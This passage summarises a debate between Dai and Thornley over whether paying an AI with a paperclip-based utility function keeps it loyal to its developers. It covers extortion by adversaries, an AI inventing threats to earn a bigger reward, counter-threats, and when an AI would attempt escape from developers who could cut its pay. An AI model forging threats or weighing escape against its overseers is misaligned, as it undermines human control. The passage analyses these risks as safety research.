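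The reward would have to arrive in time. For an AI with exactly this utility function, 394 blue paperclips reduce the badness of a catastrophe by the same factor whether there are 2,000 red ones or a million. Dai's example is therefore hard to mitigate mainly because the war ends production and may destroy what the AI has already made. An AI that can immediately spend its reward on something that will survive is in a much better position than one that must wait for the reward. A generous reward would also tempt the AI to invent threats, so the developers would need evidence that the AI could not forge.

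Dai thought developers might otherwise have to match the adversary's threat, which no company would find ethically acceptable. Thornley suggested smaller counter-threats could work. Developers might threaten to make a few red paperclips if they caught the AI helping an adversary. The worst outcome would then be that both sides carried out their threats, and the AI could best avoid it by staying loyal to the side that sees more of what it does. Alternatively, developers could test the AI with many fake threats and, each time it failed a test, have a tiny chance of making red paperclips. Thornley was unsure whether developers would accept even these measures, and thought the measures might be unnecessary.

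In some conflicts, the loser might have no way to mitigate the result. Dai imagined a war in which the winner decides whether the universe contains no red paperclips or is full of them. Resources would be almost worthless to the AI until it had nearly enough to win, and then extremely valuable, so it would no longer behave as a CARA agent with respect to money. Thornley agreed that this follows if winning is the only way to reduce the danger, but thought it unlikely to be the only way. Thornley also thought that even a fairly small chance that money could mitigate the result would restore the AI's caution.

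Dai also argued that the developers are a lasting threat to the AI because they could stop its pay through human error, a change of management or a political decision. This risk grows every year, while an escape has to succeed only once. Dai compared the arrangement to seizing an object that a scientist treasures and threatening to destroy it unless the scientist works for nominal pay. The scientist would cooperate only until they could safely steal it back.

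Thornley replied that the AI's utility function makes it behave as if it were short-sighted. At any moment it cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day. If there were a 5% chance each year that the developers would stop paying, the chance in the next 40 days would be about 0.6%, so an escape attempt with a 1% chance of failing in that time would put the $400 at greater risk.

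This reply assumes that the AI's past earnings are safe. If the developers can also confiscate its savings, it could lose more than its next $400. Developers could reduce that risk by letting the AI spend its pay as it arrives, which would also leave less for an outside extortionist to threaten.
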